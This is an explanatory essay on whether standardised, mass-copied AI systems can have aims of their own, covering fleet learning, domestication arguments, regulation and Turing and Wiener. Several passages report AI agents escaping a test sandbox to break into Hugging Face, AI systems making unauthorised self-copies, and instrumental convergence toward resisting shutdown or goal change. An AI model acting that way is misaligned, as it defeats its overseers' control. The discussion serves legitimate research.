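# Whether standardised AI systems can direct themselves, and what individual learning adds

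## Standardised systems, self-directed agency and individual learning defined

Most AI systems now in use are manufactured goods. A company trains one model, copies it, tests it, sells access to the copies and replaces them when a newer version is ready. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about what this means for agency, the capacity to act rather than just react. Some hold that a mass-produced system can only carry out aims supplied by its maker or user. Others reply that copies of one model can become different agents once their owners retrain them for different work, or once each has learned from its own separate history.

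Two accounting firms might use copies of the same model, one installed this morning and the other in use for a year. The older copy has stored notes on clients, past errors and how the partners like their memos, so the two will handle the same work differently. It is much less clear whether the older copy has any aims of its own, whether the new one already had some, and whether it matters to either question that they began as duplicates.

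### Weights, copies and instances

Both copies are large language models, which are neural networks whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets these weights, and the model thereby learns how likely each continuation of a text is. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, give a simplified example in which a model might assign "A cat is" a 90% chance of continuing with "an animal" and a 10% chance of continuing with "cute". The program picks a continuation, adds it to the text and repeats the step.

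Copies are systems that start with the same weights. An instance is one running process of a model, with its own input and its own record of events, and one copy can run many instances at once. Let *w* stand for the weights, *x* for the current input, *m* for stored notes that the surrounding software feeds in, and *r* for the random draw that picks among likely words. The output is *f*(*w*, *x*, *m*, *r*). Two copies with the same *w* can still give different answers if *x*, *m* or *r* differs. At the accounting firms, the lasting difference between copies is in *m*. Rehak (2025) points out in *AI Narrative Breakdown* that developers deliberately build in the randomness behind *r*, so an unpredictable answer is no sign of independence.

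Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of data, which changes *w* by altering the weights or adding to them. Instructions change only the input, *x*. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil imagine a model that was never trained on multiplication but can multiply as long as its input begins with a sentence telling it to add A to itself B times.

Individual learning is lasting change in one copy of a system, caused by that copy's own experience and not passed to the other copies. This is narrower than responsiveness. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on catastrophic risk, urges caution with the word "learning". A thermostat responds to every change of temperature under a rule that may never change, and a language model can respond to new examples while its weights stay the same. Nothing from those examples persists unless a surrounding system saves it. Saved notes can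 count as individual learning, although people disagree about whether they serve the same function as altered weights.

In pooled learning, by contrast, the maker combines experience from many copies into one update that all of them receive. Salay's *An Unconventional Look at AI* draws a similar distinction in biology, reserving the word "intelligent" for responses that an individual develops over its own lifetime. Cockroaches that switch foods in a shortage don't meet that standard, because their species acquired the fallback and each individual has it ready-made. A pooled update is ready-made for each copy in much the same way, even when that copy's own records went into it.

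It is also unclear what "its" refers to in "its own aims". Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, describe a home assistant that starts seventeen copies of itself to repair a slow internet connection, after which federal agents arrive to ask about unauthorised access to a defence contractor's network. Were there eighteen AI agents, or one? *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) uses five candidates for what a model's "I" could refer to: the weights, the instance, the model family, a goal and a set of preferences. Each persists under different conditions. An individual defined by its weights ends when the weights change, while one defined by its goal lasts until someone replaces that goal.

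*Where is the Mind?* (2026) adds two candidates for what the mind is, both based on personas, which are characters such as the default assistant that correspond to recognisable regions of a model's internal activity. On one view, a mind is a stretch of a conversation under one persona, so one conversation can contain two minds. On the other, the mind is the machinery behind the persona, and every stretch in which that persona is active manifests the same mind.

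If the individual is the weights, the accounting copies are one individual working in two offices, and there is no sensible way to ask whether one has an aim that the other lacks. The debate about standardisation makes most sense if the candidate agent is the copy, together with whatever it has stored, because the copy is what the firm installed and what acquires a history.

### Four meanings of "standardised"

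Systems share a design if they have the same architecture, specification and training recipe. They still end up with different weights if their training runs start from different random points.

Sharing the same weights is a stricter kind of sameness than coming from the same production line, because intact copies of a weights file are identical, while two engines built on one line differ slightly.

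Buyers and regulators can check whether AI systems behave the same way in tests. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) describes an account that comes close to making this the test of identity. On that account, AI artefacts of a given kind count as the same when they are equally trustworthy in the same contexts, however they are physically implemented. But tests only sample behaviour. Systems with different weights may pass the same tests, and two copies with identical weights may get different results once their stored notes differ.

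Under the last meaning, a system is standardised if only its maker can change it after release. A model whose weights anyone may download does not meet this condition, even while all the downloaded files are still identical.

In the strongest sense used in this debate, a standardised system exists as many copies with the same weights and specification, and its maker controls later changes. A copy with a year of accumulated notes fits this definition awkwardly. Its weights have not changed, but the notes, which the maker did not write, may have moved its behaviour away from what the maker tested.

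### Goal-directed behaviour, self-direction and moral responsibility

Behaviour is goal-directed if it reliably steers towards an outcome, whoever chose that outcome. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) measures this by how far a system acts as if someone had designed or trained it for a particular quantifiable objective, which does not depend on the system's inner states. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, define AI agents by goal-directed action under limited external control. By autonomy they mean that the system works without step-by-step guidance, so a user can still set the goal. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, attribute a little agency even to a robotic vacuum cleaner that maps a room and checks the floor for dust. Both accounting copies easily meet this standard.

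Self-directed agency is the capacity to guide one's own conduct by anticipating and evaluating it, and to revise the goals or standards used in doing so. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil make a similar distinction. They say that every autonomous system pursues goals that a designer (or, metaphorically, nature) gave it, but only a "purposive" one develops further goals along the way. For example, a capuchin monkey learns from its peers to crack food open with a stone, and may then adopt the goal of cracking whatever else it finds.

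A system can invent new steps towards an end without revising the end itself. *Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI* (2025) classes AutoGPT, a program in which a language model writes and works through its own task list, as self-directed because it defines and refines its own objectives. That seems generous, since the user supplies the end. Chai and Railton observe that present systems are mostly free to choose sub-goals and plans, while humans specify the ends. If the year-old copy found a faster way to reconcile accounts, it would have changed its means. It would have changed a standard if, after evaluating its past work, it began to judge reconciliations by whether the client could follow them instead of by speed.

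*From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* (2026) holds that agentic systems can already represent, evaluate and revise their own goals. It proposes indicators that researchers might use to recognise such revision, but because the paper is theoretical, it cannot establish how often systems revise their goals or whether they revise more than sub-goals.

Moral responsibility requires more than self-direction. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* that a fully autonomous agent must set its own goals, choose among an adequate range of worthwhile options, and reflect critically on the values behind its choices. Those values must be authentically its own, and it needs attitudes such as self-respect. A moral agent must also be able to recognise moral requirements. A bear that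 steals food from campers acts purposefully, but nobody blames it. Similarly, a copy could direct itself in the sense at issue without deserving blame for anything.

Consciousness is a separate question. Formosa and colleagues cite bacteria, which swim towards nutrients and away from harm, as basic agents that need no awareness, and van Lier and Muñoz-Gil designed their account of agency not to presuppose it. Chai and Railton discuss the agency of AI agents at length, though they see little reason at present to credit them with felt experience. Rehak is stricter and requires a moment of conscious decision for agency. Anyone who accepts that condition and thinks current systems are unconscious can deny that they are agents without appealing to the fact that they come in copies.

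### The argument from standardisation

No published text appears to set out the whole argument. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil come closest, writing that nothing about artificial "agents" as particular individuals affects what those systems do, and that a language model built for a use need only be an agent of a certain *type*. The reconstruction below combines claims that different writers hold.

1. The maker fixes the goal-setting states of its system, and every copy leaves the maker with the same ones.
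2. A system directs itself only if some of the standards that guide it are its own.
3. Nothing that happens to a copy after release makes those standards its own.

Therefore no copy directs itself.

Goal-setting states are whatever in a system's weights and standing instructions determines what it steers towards and how it approaches a task. They do not include the tasks themselves, so two users can give two copies different tasks without giving them different standards.

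Rehak supports premise 1 by claiming that AI systems get their "intentions" from outside and that their results are mainly the product of design decisions. The argument from industrial production supports the same premise by appeal to how companies train, copy and certify models. Arbel and colleagues argue that an AI's objectives emerge from a mixture of training, prompts and accumulated memories that no human fully controls or observes, and that these objectives often differ from what makers and users want. This is evidence against the word "fixes" in the premise, but not against the claim that copies are the same at release, because copying reproduces an accident of training as faithfully as an intended result.

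Premise 2 depends on the condition of authenticity that Formosa and colleagues take from theories of personal autonomy. They compare present AI systems to people whose values come from an oppressive upbringing, except that the systems cannot critically revise what training imposed. Those who argue that a maker's aims are never the system's own defend this premise and add that an aim's origin can disqualify it. Others hold the stricter view that only beings that maintain themselves, as organisms do, have standards of their own; on that view, no amount of ordinary training or use could give an AI system such standards. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel avoid the premise because their definition does not depend on whose goal it is. However, they therefore describe only goal-directed behaviour, which is compatible with the argument.

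Premise 3 can mean that copies do not change (the strong reading) or that they change but the changes are not their own (the weak reading). Formosa and colleagues lean towards the strong reading when they describe current systems as static and unable to learn from experience in real time. As a general description, that is out of date. Chai and Railton, in a text updated in July 2026, report that most modern agents have components for memory and continual adaptation, and that test-time training lets some adapt while they carry out a task. This is compatible with the weak reading. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil say that chatbots learn from their users, but that people still prescribe what they should learn and how.

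Even so, these two writers do not think the obstacle is permanent. They look for an "individual LLM agent" whose goals depend on its own experiences, and they find a candidate in a simulated town where each character runs on ChatGPT with its own growing memory. The philosophers Wayne Christensen and Cliff Hooker deny premise 3 on more general grounds, with a theory that learning can make a system self-directed. Whether real copies change enough for such a theory to apply is partly an empirical question about how much fine-tuning changes *w* and how much memory and deployment history change *m*.

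The three premises do not quite yield the conclusion. Premise 3 is that nothing after release makes the standards a copy's own, but they could have been its own from the start. Premise 1 rules this out only with a further assumption. One could add that whatever a maker fixes belongs to the maker, but this would apply equally to a machine built once and never duplicated, so standardisation would be irrelevant. For the copying to matter, the argument needs the unstated assumption that what is shared cannot be one's own. Whether an agent must differ from its copies depends on whether that assumption is true.

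A related argument appears in Conscious Entities (2015), a blog on the philosophy of mind. The post imagines a robot, Crimbot 1, that does something bad, after which its owners load its program into a new body and wipe the old one. They could load the program into any number of bodies, and it would be odd to punish every copy for what one robot did. The post concludes that such machines lack personal identity and so cannot be moral agents. But the puzzle is about which copy should answer for a past act. Every copy, including those that did not commit the crime, might still have aims of its own now.

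## The argument from industrial production

The argument from industrial production defends premise 1, that the maker fixes the goal-setting states every copy has at release, and premise 3, that nothing after release makes a copy's standards its own. A company that sells copies of an AI system has commercial and legal reasons to keep them alike. Training rewards a system for useful work and not for looking after itself, so, the argument goes, it gives the system no drives of its own. Testing and approval discourage changes that the maker has not planned. Where systems keep learning after sale, the maker can pool what they learn and share it across all copies.

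### Selection for useful work

The engineer Eric Drexler makes the fullest case for the claim about training in *The Resource Frame* (revised January 2026). He contrasts two ways of thinking about AI. In the "creature frame", an advanced system is something like an animal, with goals to pursue and an existence to protect. In the "resource frame", AI is a pool of capabilities that people can shape, combine and direct. Drexler thinks the creature frame comes naturally to people, and misleads them, because all the intelligence they had met before AI came from biological evolution.

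His case depends on what evolution and machine learning each keep. An organism must stay alive to do anything else, and if it dies without reproducing, it passes nothing on. Inherited capacities therefore exist because they, or traits genetically tied to them, helped ancestors to reproduce. In machine learning, developers keep weights that reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly a model does on its training tasks. They also keep architectures that learn efficiently, and data and procedures that reliably produce useful models. An individual system's own survival is not one of their criteria. Even a poor set of weights contributes to later versions, because the next adjustment starts from it.

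Drexler concludes that this process yields responsive agency by default, meaning that a system applies its intelligence to a task when someone prompts it or gives it a role, and has no standing aims of its own. Much of what organisms need is optional for AI. An animal must act to stay alive, but a model can sit in storage for a year and then answer a question as well as before. It doesn't need to reproduce or repair itself, because engineers can copy and update it.

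Drexler accepts that AI systems can and do pursue goals, but distinguishes foundational drives from what he calls contingent agency. A drive is foundational if it organises everything else in the system, as survival and reproduction do in animals. Agency is contingent if it results from particular conditions or design choices. For example, developers may train a system on records of people pursuing goals, build an architecture that holds a goal in place over time, or use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for the results of its actions. Even with reinforcement learning, Drexler notes, people outside the system specify the reward, which works by changing the system's weights. Learning to win a game does not in itself make a program want to play. People can address contingent agency by changing the training, the architecture or the rules, while a foundational drive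 would be much harder to remove.

Drexler's claim is about defaults, and it is too weak to support the argument from standardisation. He says that his opponents must show that *every* sufficiently capable AI becomes a dangerous autonomous agent, while he need only show that some capable designs remain steerable. That is reasonable in a debate about safety, but the conclusion of the argument from standardisation is that *no* copy directs itself. If a company built a system that kept and revised its own goals, then sold a million copies, nothing in Drexler's essay would count against the agency of those copies.

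Survival drives also differ from self-direction. A system could evaluate its conduct and revise its standards without caring whether anyone switched it off, and many animals fight to survive without ever examining a standard. Drexler's account supports the narrower claim that whatever a copy steers towards on its first day came from a process that people set up for their own purposes.

### Domestication and uniform copies

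In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reach a similar position from evolutionary theory. They start from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals in a population must vary, the variants must survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring must resemble their parents in the relevant traits. These conditions do not require DNA, so software can meet them.

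A population can also meet these conditions to a greater or lesser degree. Boudry and Friederich borrow a framework from the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith, who locates populations in a "Darwinian space". Its dimensions include how faithfully individuals replicate and how far their success depends on their own features rather than on luck. Paradigm cases have plenty of mutation and reliable but imperfect copying. Most computer viruses are marginal cases because they multiply at different rates but have no source of variation.

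Identical copies of one AI model resemble those viruses. The Price equation, a general formula for how the average value of a trait changes between generations, shows why selection has little to act on. Let *z* be the value of the trait in an individual, *n* the number of copies that it leaves, and Δ*z* any change in the trait during copying. Then:

change in average *z* = Cov(*n*, *z*) / average *n* + average of (*n* × Δ*z*) / average *n*

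The covariance, Cov(*n*, *z*), is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more copies. Suppose a maker releases 1,000 copies of a model, and all of them score 5 for persistence after a refusal. Even if some are copied far more often than others, the covariance is zero because *z* is the same for all of them. Exact copying makes Δ*z* zero as well, so the average stays at 5. Suppose instead that owners fine-tune their models so that half score 4 and half score 6, and that each model scoring 4 leaves one copy while each scoring 6 leaves three. The next generation has 500 models scoring 4 and 1,500 scoring 6, and the average rises to 5.5.

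Selection therefore cannot favour one newly made copy over another, but it can still operate among different models and among copies that owners have altered. Boudry and Friederich argue that even then the outcome depends on who does the selecting. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction. AI systems currently meet this definition because people decide which ones to develop, approve and release. GPT-5, for example, did not arise from GPT-4 competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself.

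Dog breeding meets all of Lewontin's conditions, yet it has produced many meek and obedient breeds, partly because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. The result depends on what the breeder wants, so an army that selected AI systems for lethality would domesticate them without making them safe. Boudry and Friederich add that engineers borrow improvements from rival products and redesign whole systems at once, whereas natural selection mostly works through small changes within separate lines of descent.

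The comparison with dogs supports premise 1, because it gives human makers a controlling role in shaping their systems. It gives less support to the conclusion that copies have no aims. Breeders made sheepdogs keen to herd, but few people would infer from this that a sheepdog has no aims of its own.

### Variation after release

Boudry and Friederich were answering Dan Hendrycks, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks argues that AI development will satisfy Lewontin's conditions, and he expects some of the variation to come from customers. People who want an assistant have reason to fine-tune a generic model for their own needs, and companies will give their agents different goals and limits. One firm might tell its agents never to break the law, while a less scrupulous firm tells them only to avoid getting caught. The looser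 rule allows more options, so agents that follow it will tend to do better and competitors will imitate them.

Inheritance occurs when developers build new agents from old ones. Hendrycks thinks selection could transform the AI population quickly, since a new generation might take minutes. He predicts that the most successful agents will be selfish, in the sense that their behaviour spreads their own information at the expense of others, whether or not they intend it to.

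If Hendrycks is right about customers, the uniformity of AI systems when they leave the manufacturer settles very little. Boudry and Friederich reply that he switches between two meanings of natural selection. Lewontin's conditions cover deliberate breeding as well as blind selection, but only blind selection generally rewards selfishness. Competition between airlines, for example, made flying safer because passengers and regulators wanted safety. But Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that selection could produce selfish and dominant agents if AI systems went "feral", copying themselves and competing for resources without human supervision.

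In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argued in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that such conditions may be close. In their abstract, included in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment.

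The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* argues that the analogy with farm animals gives false comfort. Breeders of animals and plants selected for traits that left human control intact, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may be what lets a system escape control. Attempts to restrict copying could make matters worse unless they succeed completely, because the systems that evade the restrictions will be the ones that multiply, as happens with bacteria that survive antibiotics.

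In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes and answers a further objection, about models whose weights anyone may download. The three scientists think the process looks more like ecology than husbandry, because copying and altering these models takes few resources, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. Boudry answers that many breeders with different tastes are still breeders, as medieval farmers were when they developed crops, and that a variety of tastes makes it less likely that every line will end up selfish. He adds that decades of selection for skill have not made chess programs harder to control, but this is weak evidence, since a chess program can act only on a board.

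The two sides also disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system that picks a coding agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a new version, and tests the result. Müller and his co-authors see it as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry points out that the agents compete on coding benchmarks that people designed, so humans still determine which agents have offspring.

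Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, responded in July that breeders can judge a complex AI system only by its outward behaviour and may therefore miss rare but catastrophic failures. They cite work in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit prompt, and other work in which systems exploited weaknesses in host computers to make unauthorised copies. They accept that evolution did not produce these abilities, but argue that self-copying makes an ecosystem scenario possible. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, agrees that breeders can judge only outward behaviour, but notes that dog breeders worked under the same limitation for millennia. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, consider the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but hard to govern by without measurable thresholds.

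A system that copied itself against its maker's wishes would no longer be standardised in the strong sense, because its maker would have lost control of later changes. Its copies could still be as uniform as factory products, and selection could not produce new traits without some heritable variation. Domestication describes the products that companies sell now better than blind selection does. However, a customer who downloads and retrains a model also acts as a breeder, so the original maker does not always determine what a copy becomes.

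### Instrumental convergence

A system might come to protect itself even if it did not evolve. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea, now known as instrumental convergence, that certain sub-goals are useful for almost any final goal. The usual examples are staying in operation, acquiring resources and preventing changes to one's goals.

A robot whose final goal is to deliver as many parcels as possible will deliver none while it is off, more if it has a second battery, and probably fewer if someone gives it a different goal. If the robot can work this out and acts on it, it has reason to avoid being switched off, take a second battery and resist a new goal, whether or not its maker thought of any of these.

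If this happened, the copies would steer towards some things the maker had not chosen. Drexler accepts the reasoning only if the system actually pursues a final goal, a condition he thinks people often forget. A system that merely reasons about goals when asked does not meet it.

Boudry says that if nobody asks an AI system anything, it will sit there until the end of time. This is true of a language model on its own, but companies now sell agents that can work on a task for hours, and the task can serve as a final goal while it lasts. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A commenter on Boudry's essay called this functional self-preservation. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the test's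 scoring program worked. On METR's reading, the agents were using unauthorised means to pursue a goal that the test had given them. This is serious, but it fits contingent agency better than a foundational drive to survive.

Even a clear case of instrumental convergence would be a poor example of self-direction, because the sub-goals all serve a final goal that the system leaves unchanged. One of those sub-goals is to stop the final goal from changing. A robot that protects its delivery goal from every revision may be dangerous, but it is not revising its standards. Convergence also would not give the copies different aims, since 1,000 robots with the same final goal would all arrive at the same kinds of sub-goal.

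### Goals learned from human text

Language models learn from the writing of people who want to stay alive, gain power and complete long projects. They pick up these human patterns of goal-seeking, including some their makers don't want, and can reproduce them when the context activates them. Drexler calls this the mimicry channel. He expects these patterns to be easier to modify than foundational drives, because they depend on context and came from training data.

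Boudry goes further and says that deceptive output from a language model only appears to be deception, like a chatbot's declaration of love. He thinks a moth whose wing markings mislead predators is different, even though the moth understands nothing. The markings affect how many copies of the moth's genes survive, so there is something whose interests the trick serves. He says a deployed model's future spread does not depend on whether it deceives anyone.

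This is hard to reconcile with Boudry's argument elsewhere, in his account of domestication, that AI companies respond to deceptive behaviour by retraining their models and selecting against it. Hendrycks notes that a product can win users merely by appearing useful. If both are right, then whether a model misleads people and whether they notice both affect which weights developers keep and copy.

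Behaviour can be goal-directed whether the goals behind it are real or mimicked. Müller and colleagues similarly argue that deception is dangerous whether it evolved or emerged from training, because either way it gives a system leverage over people.

As for premise 1, patterns learned from human text are accidents of training that every copy shares at release. But context helps determine which patterns appear, so two copies in different offices might steer towards different things before either had learned anything from its work.

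### Approval and later changes

A test result applies to the version tested. If a maker tests one copy and then lets 1,000 copies each change in their own way, the result may no longer be true of any of them, and the maker may need 1,000 tests to regain the same assurance. The simplest solution is to freeze the weights on approval and release any later change as a new version with its own test.

The rules for medical devices are more flexible. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a maker submit a predetermined change control plan for future changes to a device. FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan for AI software describe the planned modifications, assess their impact, and set out the methods for developing, validating and implementing them. FDA reviews the plan along with the device,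 and the maker can then make the changes it covers without a new submission for each.

The FDA issued this guidance on 18 August 2025, after a first final version in December 2024. It also covers when a change still requires a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The guidance is not binding law, and the law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA's statement that such documents create no legally enforceable responsibilities.

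The maker of a program that looks for tumours in lung scans might plan to retrain it every three months on images from new scanners. The maker would release the new weights only if they missed no more tumours than the old ones on a fixed set of test images. Once the FDA had authorised the device with this plan, the maker could release each version that passed. A version that also looked for heart disease would fall outside the plan.

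These plans can allow copies to differ. According to Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a plan should specify whether changes are "global", applying uniformly to every device, or "local", varying with the patients or the clinical site. It should also specify whether the changes happen automatically or need human action. One hospital's copy of the lung program could therefore adapt to that hospital's scanners and end up with different weights from another hospital's copy. Regulators can accept this divergence if the maker has described its limits in advance and shown how to check it.

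The EU AI Act takes a similar approach. As adopted in 2024, it requires a new conformity assessment (a check against the Act's requirements) when someone substantially modifies a high-risk system. Under Article 43, changes to a system that keeps learning do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them for the first assessment. Article 15 requires developers to reduce the risk that a system's biased outputs will feed back into its later learning. These duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

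Liability gives makers another reason for caution. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it was defective. According to its recitals, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. A maker who lets each copy learn freely therefore takes on a risk it cannot fully test for.

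These rules support the strong reading of premise 3, on which copies do not change, but only for some products. An accounting firm can fine-tune a language model and let it store notes for a year without submitting a plan to the FDA. Approval also governs which changes a maker may permit, which is different from what a system is capable of. Airline pilots can direct themselves even though they train to common standards, pass similar tests and follow the same checklists.

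### Pooled learning in a fleet of 1,000 robots

A maker that wants its products to improve after sale but stay alike can pool their experience. Drexler calls this fleet learning. He says that knowledge, capability and patterns of behaviour persist in such a fleet, but no individual entity does.

Suppose a company has 1,000 identical robots working in warehouses. Robot 417 lifts a damp cardboard box with its usual grip, and the bottom tears. The robot records the camera image, the force it used and the result, and sends the record to the company. Engineers combine it with records from the other 999 robots, train a new version of the shared weights, test it and install it on every robot that night. The next day, all 1,000 robots support damp boxes from below, and those that have never lifted one do it as well as robot 417.

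All the robots had the same weights before the accident, and all had the same new weights after that night's update. If Robot 417 had adjusted its own weights on the spot, it would have differed from the others until the update overwrote its adjustment.

The maker also decides how much one robot's lesson counts, and the robot has no part in that decision. One simple method is to average the changes from all the robots. If robot 417's change is *d* and the other 999 robots have no change, then *u* is *d*/1,000, and even robot 417 loses almost all of what it learned. To keep the lesson, engineers must give it more weight or train specifically on the record of the accident.

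Shared learning has clear commercial appeal. If each robot meets a damp box once in 1,000 days on average, a robot learning alone would typically wait nearly three years for its first chance to learn about one, while the fleet as a whole meets about one a day.

Pooled learning gives premise 3 its best support from industrial practice because it allows for robots that keep improving after release. Robot 417 improves only because the whole product line changes, so pointing to its improvement does not answer the argument. If the update also changed a standard, so that the robots now put keeping a box intact ahead of delivering it quickly, the company's engineers would have evaluated the robots' conduct and revised the standard, and the robots would have received the result.

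This assumes that the candidate agent is the individual robot. Someone who identified the agent with the shared weights could say that a single agent with 1,000 bodies had learned from an accident to one of them. Even so, the engineers would have chosen what that agent learned.

### Buyers who want a system that adapts

Pooling suits lessons that hold in every warehouse, such as that damp cardboard is weak, but not lessons that hold at only one site. If 500 customers want their robots to stop two metres from a person, and 500 with narrow aisles want half a metre, an average of 1.25 metres satisfies none of them. The maker could keep the weights the same and give each robot a description of its site as input. But if each robot builds up that description through its own work and saves it, the copies' experiences create lasting differences between them.

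Customers may have other reasons not to pool what their systems learn. A firm might refuse to share its clients' records with a maker that also supplies its competitors, and a profitable discovery is worth less once every rival's copy of the system has it. Hendrycks expects individuals, companies and armed forces all to want agents specialised for their own purposes. The FDA provides for local changes to meet the same kind of need, since patients and clinical sites differ.

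Drexler also expects demand for AI with cumulative skills and a lasting understanding of its work. He denies that this requires a continuing self with a drive to preserve itself, and thinks such a drive would not help with the tasks. He may be right, but individual learning does not require such a drive either. An assistant can learn one firm's habits and keep what it has learned without trying to prevent its replacement.

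When customers will pay for adaptation, makers therefore have a reason to allow the individual learning that fleet updates erase. The strong reading of premise 3 fails as a general claim about manufactured systems, although it may hold for particular products. The weak reading, that copies change but the changes are not their own, is harder to refute. The year-old copy at the accounting firm may write memos differently from a new one only because the partners told it what they liked. Its standards would then have come partly from a customer instead of entirely from the maker, but it would still be unclear whether any of them were the copy's own.

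## The argument that a maker's aims are not the system's own

If the accounting copy writes short memos because the partners like them, the copy may now prefer short memos itself, or it may only be carrying out the partners' preference. The argument from origin holds that the preference is still the partners', because a system whose aims were chosen by someone else serves that person's aims and has none of its own.

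Premise 2 is that a system directs itself only if some of its standards are its own. This argument supports it with an account of what makes a standard someone else's. People who argue this way make two different claims, and a good reply to one may not answer the other. Some think the aims at work in a machine are literally its maker's, as the purpose of a letter belongs to the writer and not to the pen. Others accept that a machine could have aims but say they would not be authentic, because it would have acquired them in the wrong way.

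### Lovelace, Turing and the child machine

In the 1840s Ada Lovelace wrote notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage. She warned readers not to exaggerate its powers, writing that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do only what people know how to order it to do. Her main example was a procedure for calculating the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence important in mathematics. The same 25 cards specified the operations however far the engine continued. She knew that the engine could produce results nobody had worked out before, but she denied that it could anticipate mathematical truths by itself. Later writers extended her remark to aims, which she wasn't writing about.

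Turing (1950) agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace's remark was reasonable given the machines she knew, but did not rule out a machine that learns. He answered the complaint that machines never do anything new by saying that nobody can be certain their own original work did not grow from something they were taught. He also said that machines often surprised him, usually because he had been careless in predicting what they would do. Surprise is weak evidence either way, since the weather also surprises people.

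Turing's main proposal was to build a "child machine" and educate it. He reasoned that an adult mind results from its initial state, its education and its other experience. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and lots of blank sheets. The teacher would send reward signals to make the machine more likely to repeat what it had just done, and punishment signals to make it less likely to. Because these signals carry little information, the machine would also need a language in which to receive orders.

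In one of Turing's examples, a teacher tells a machine to do its homework. The machine records that the teacher said so, combines this with a stored statement that everything the teacher says is true, and derives an instruction to do the homework. Its builders have made it act on any instruction it classes as well established. The homework is clearly the teacher's aim. But Turing thought the machine might also produce some rules itself, such as not to use a method once it has found a quicker one.

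Turing expected the teacher to be largely ignorant of what went on inside the pupil. If so, it is misleading to say that the machine can do only what people know how to order it to do, because nobody would have known how to order the particular rules it learned. This reply does not refute the claim about aims, because Turing describes learning as a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher "or some other criterion". A pupil may have no aim except to please the teacher, even if it finds ways to do so that the teacher would never have imagined.

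He also asked how a machine's rules can change if they already describe how it will react to everything that happens to it. He answered that only the less fundamental rules change, and suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. Presumably he meant that individual laws change while the constitution stays in place. Modern versions of the argument from origin place the maker's aims among the fundamental rules that stay fixed.

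### A checkers program that beat its programmer

By 1960 some machines could learn well enough to test these ideas. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he rejected the popular assumption that a machine can produce only what people put into it. His main example was IBM's checkers (draughts) programs, which could learn.

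A simple program of this kind chooses moves by a weighted score. With only two factors, it might be:

score = *a* × (pieces gained) + *b* × (mobility gained)

Suppose that *a*, the weight on pieces, is 3 and *b*, the weight on mobility, is 1. A move that gains one piece but loses one unit of mobility scores 2, while a move that gains one unit of mobility and no pieces scores 1, so the program takes the piece. A learning program periodically reviews its past games and works out which weights would have matched the wins best. If it changes *a* to 1 and *b* to 2, the same moves score −1 and 2, and it chooses mobility.

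Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, such programs could clearly outplay the people who had programmed them. He concluded that their makers no longer had fully effective control over them, and that the programs showed originality even in how they weighted their strategy. He accepted that the list of factors might stay rigid, but the measure of success also stayed fixed. The program changed *a* and *b* to win more games, and nothing in this process could have given it any aim other than winning.

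Most of the dangers that Wiener describes do not require machines with aims of their own. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner by making bottles that nobody will buy. A machine trained on war games could win on points and destroy the country it was defending. Both machines do harm by pursuing exactly the aim they were given. Wiener goes further when he compares machines to slaves. He says that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together, and that many a clever Greek slave must have dominated his Roman master. But a Greek slave had wants of his own, and whether a machine has any is the point in dispute.

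Arthur Samuel, who wrote IBM's checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. In the passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Samuel Quotes*, he denies that a machine has a will. He argues that any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's, or subsidiary intentions derived from these by rules the programmer specified. The new values of *a* and *b* fit this description well, because Samuel wanted the program to win and wrote the rules it used to learn how to win.

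However, the new weights also depend on the games, which Samuel did not script. Two copies of the program that played different opponents might learn to value mobility differently. Samuel could answer that he approved in advance any weights that won, just as a shop owner who tells the manager to stock whatever sells has approved goods the owner has never heard of. This is a good answer as long as the weights serve winning, but it would not cover an aim that served nothing the programmer wanted.

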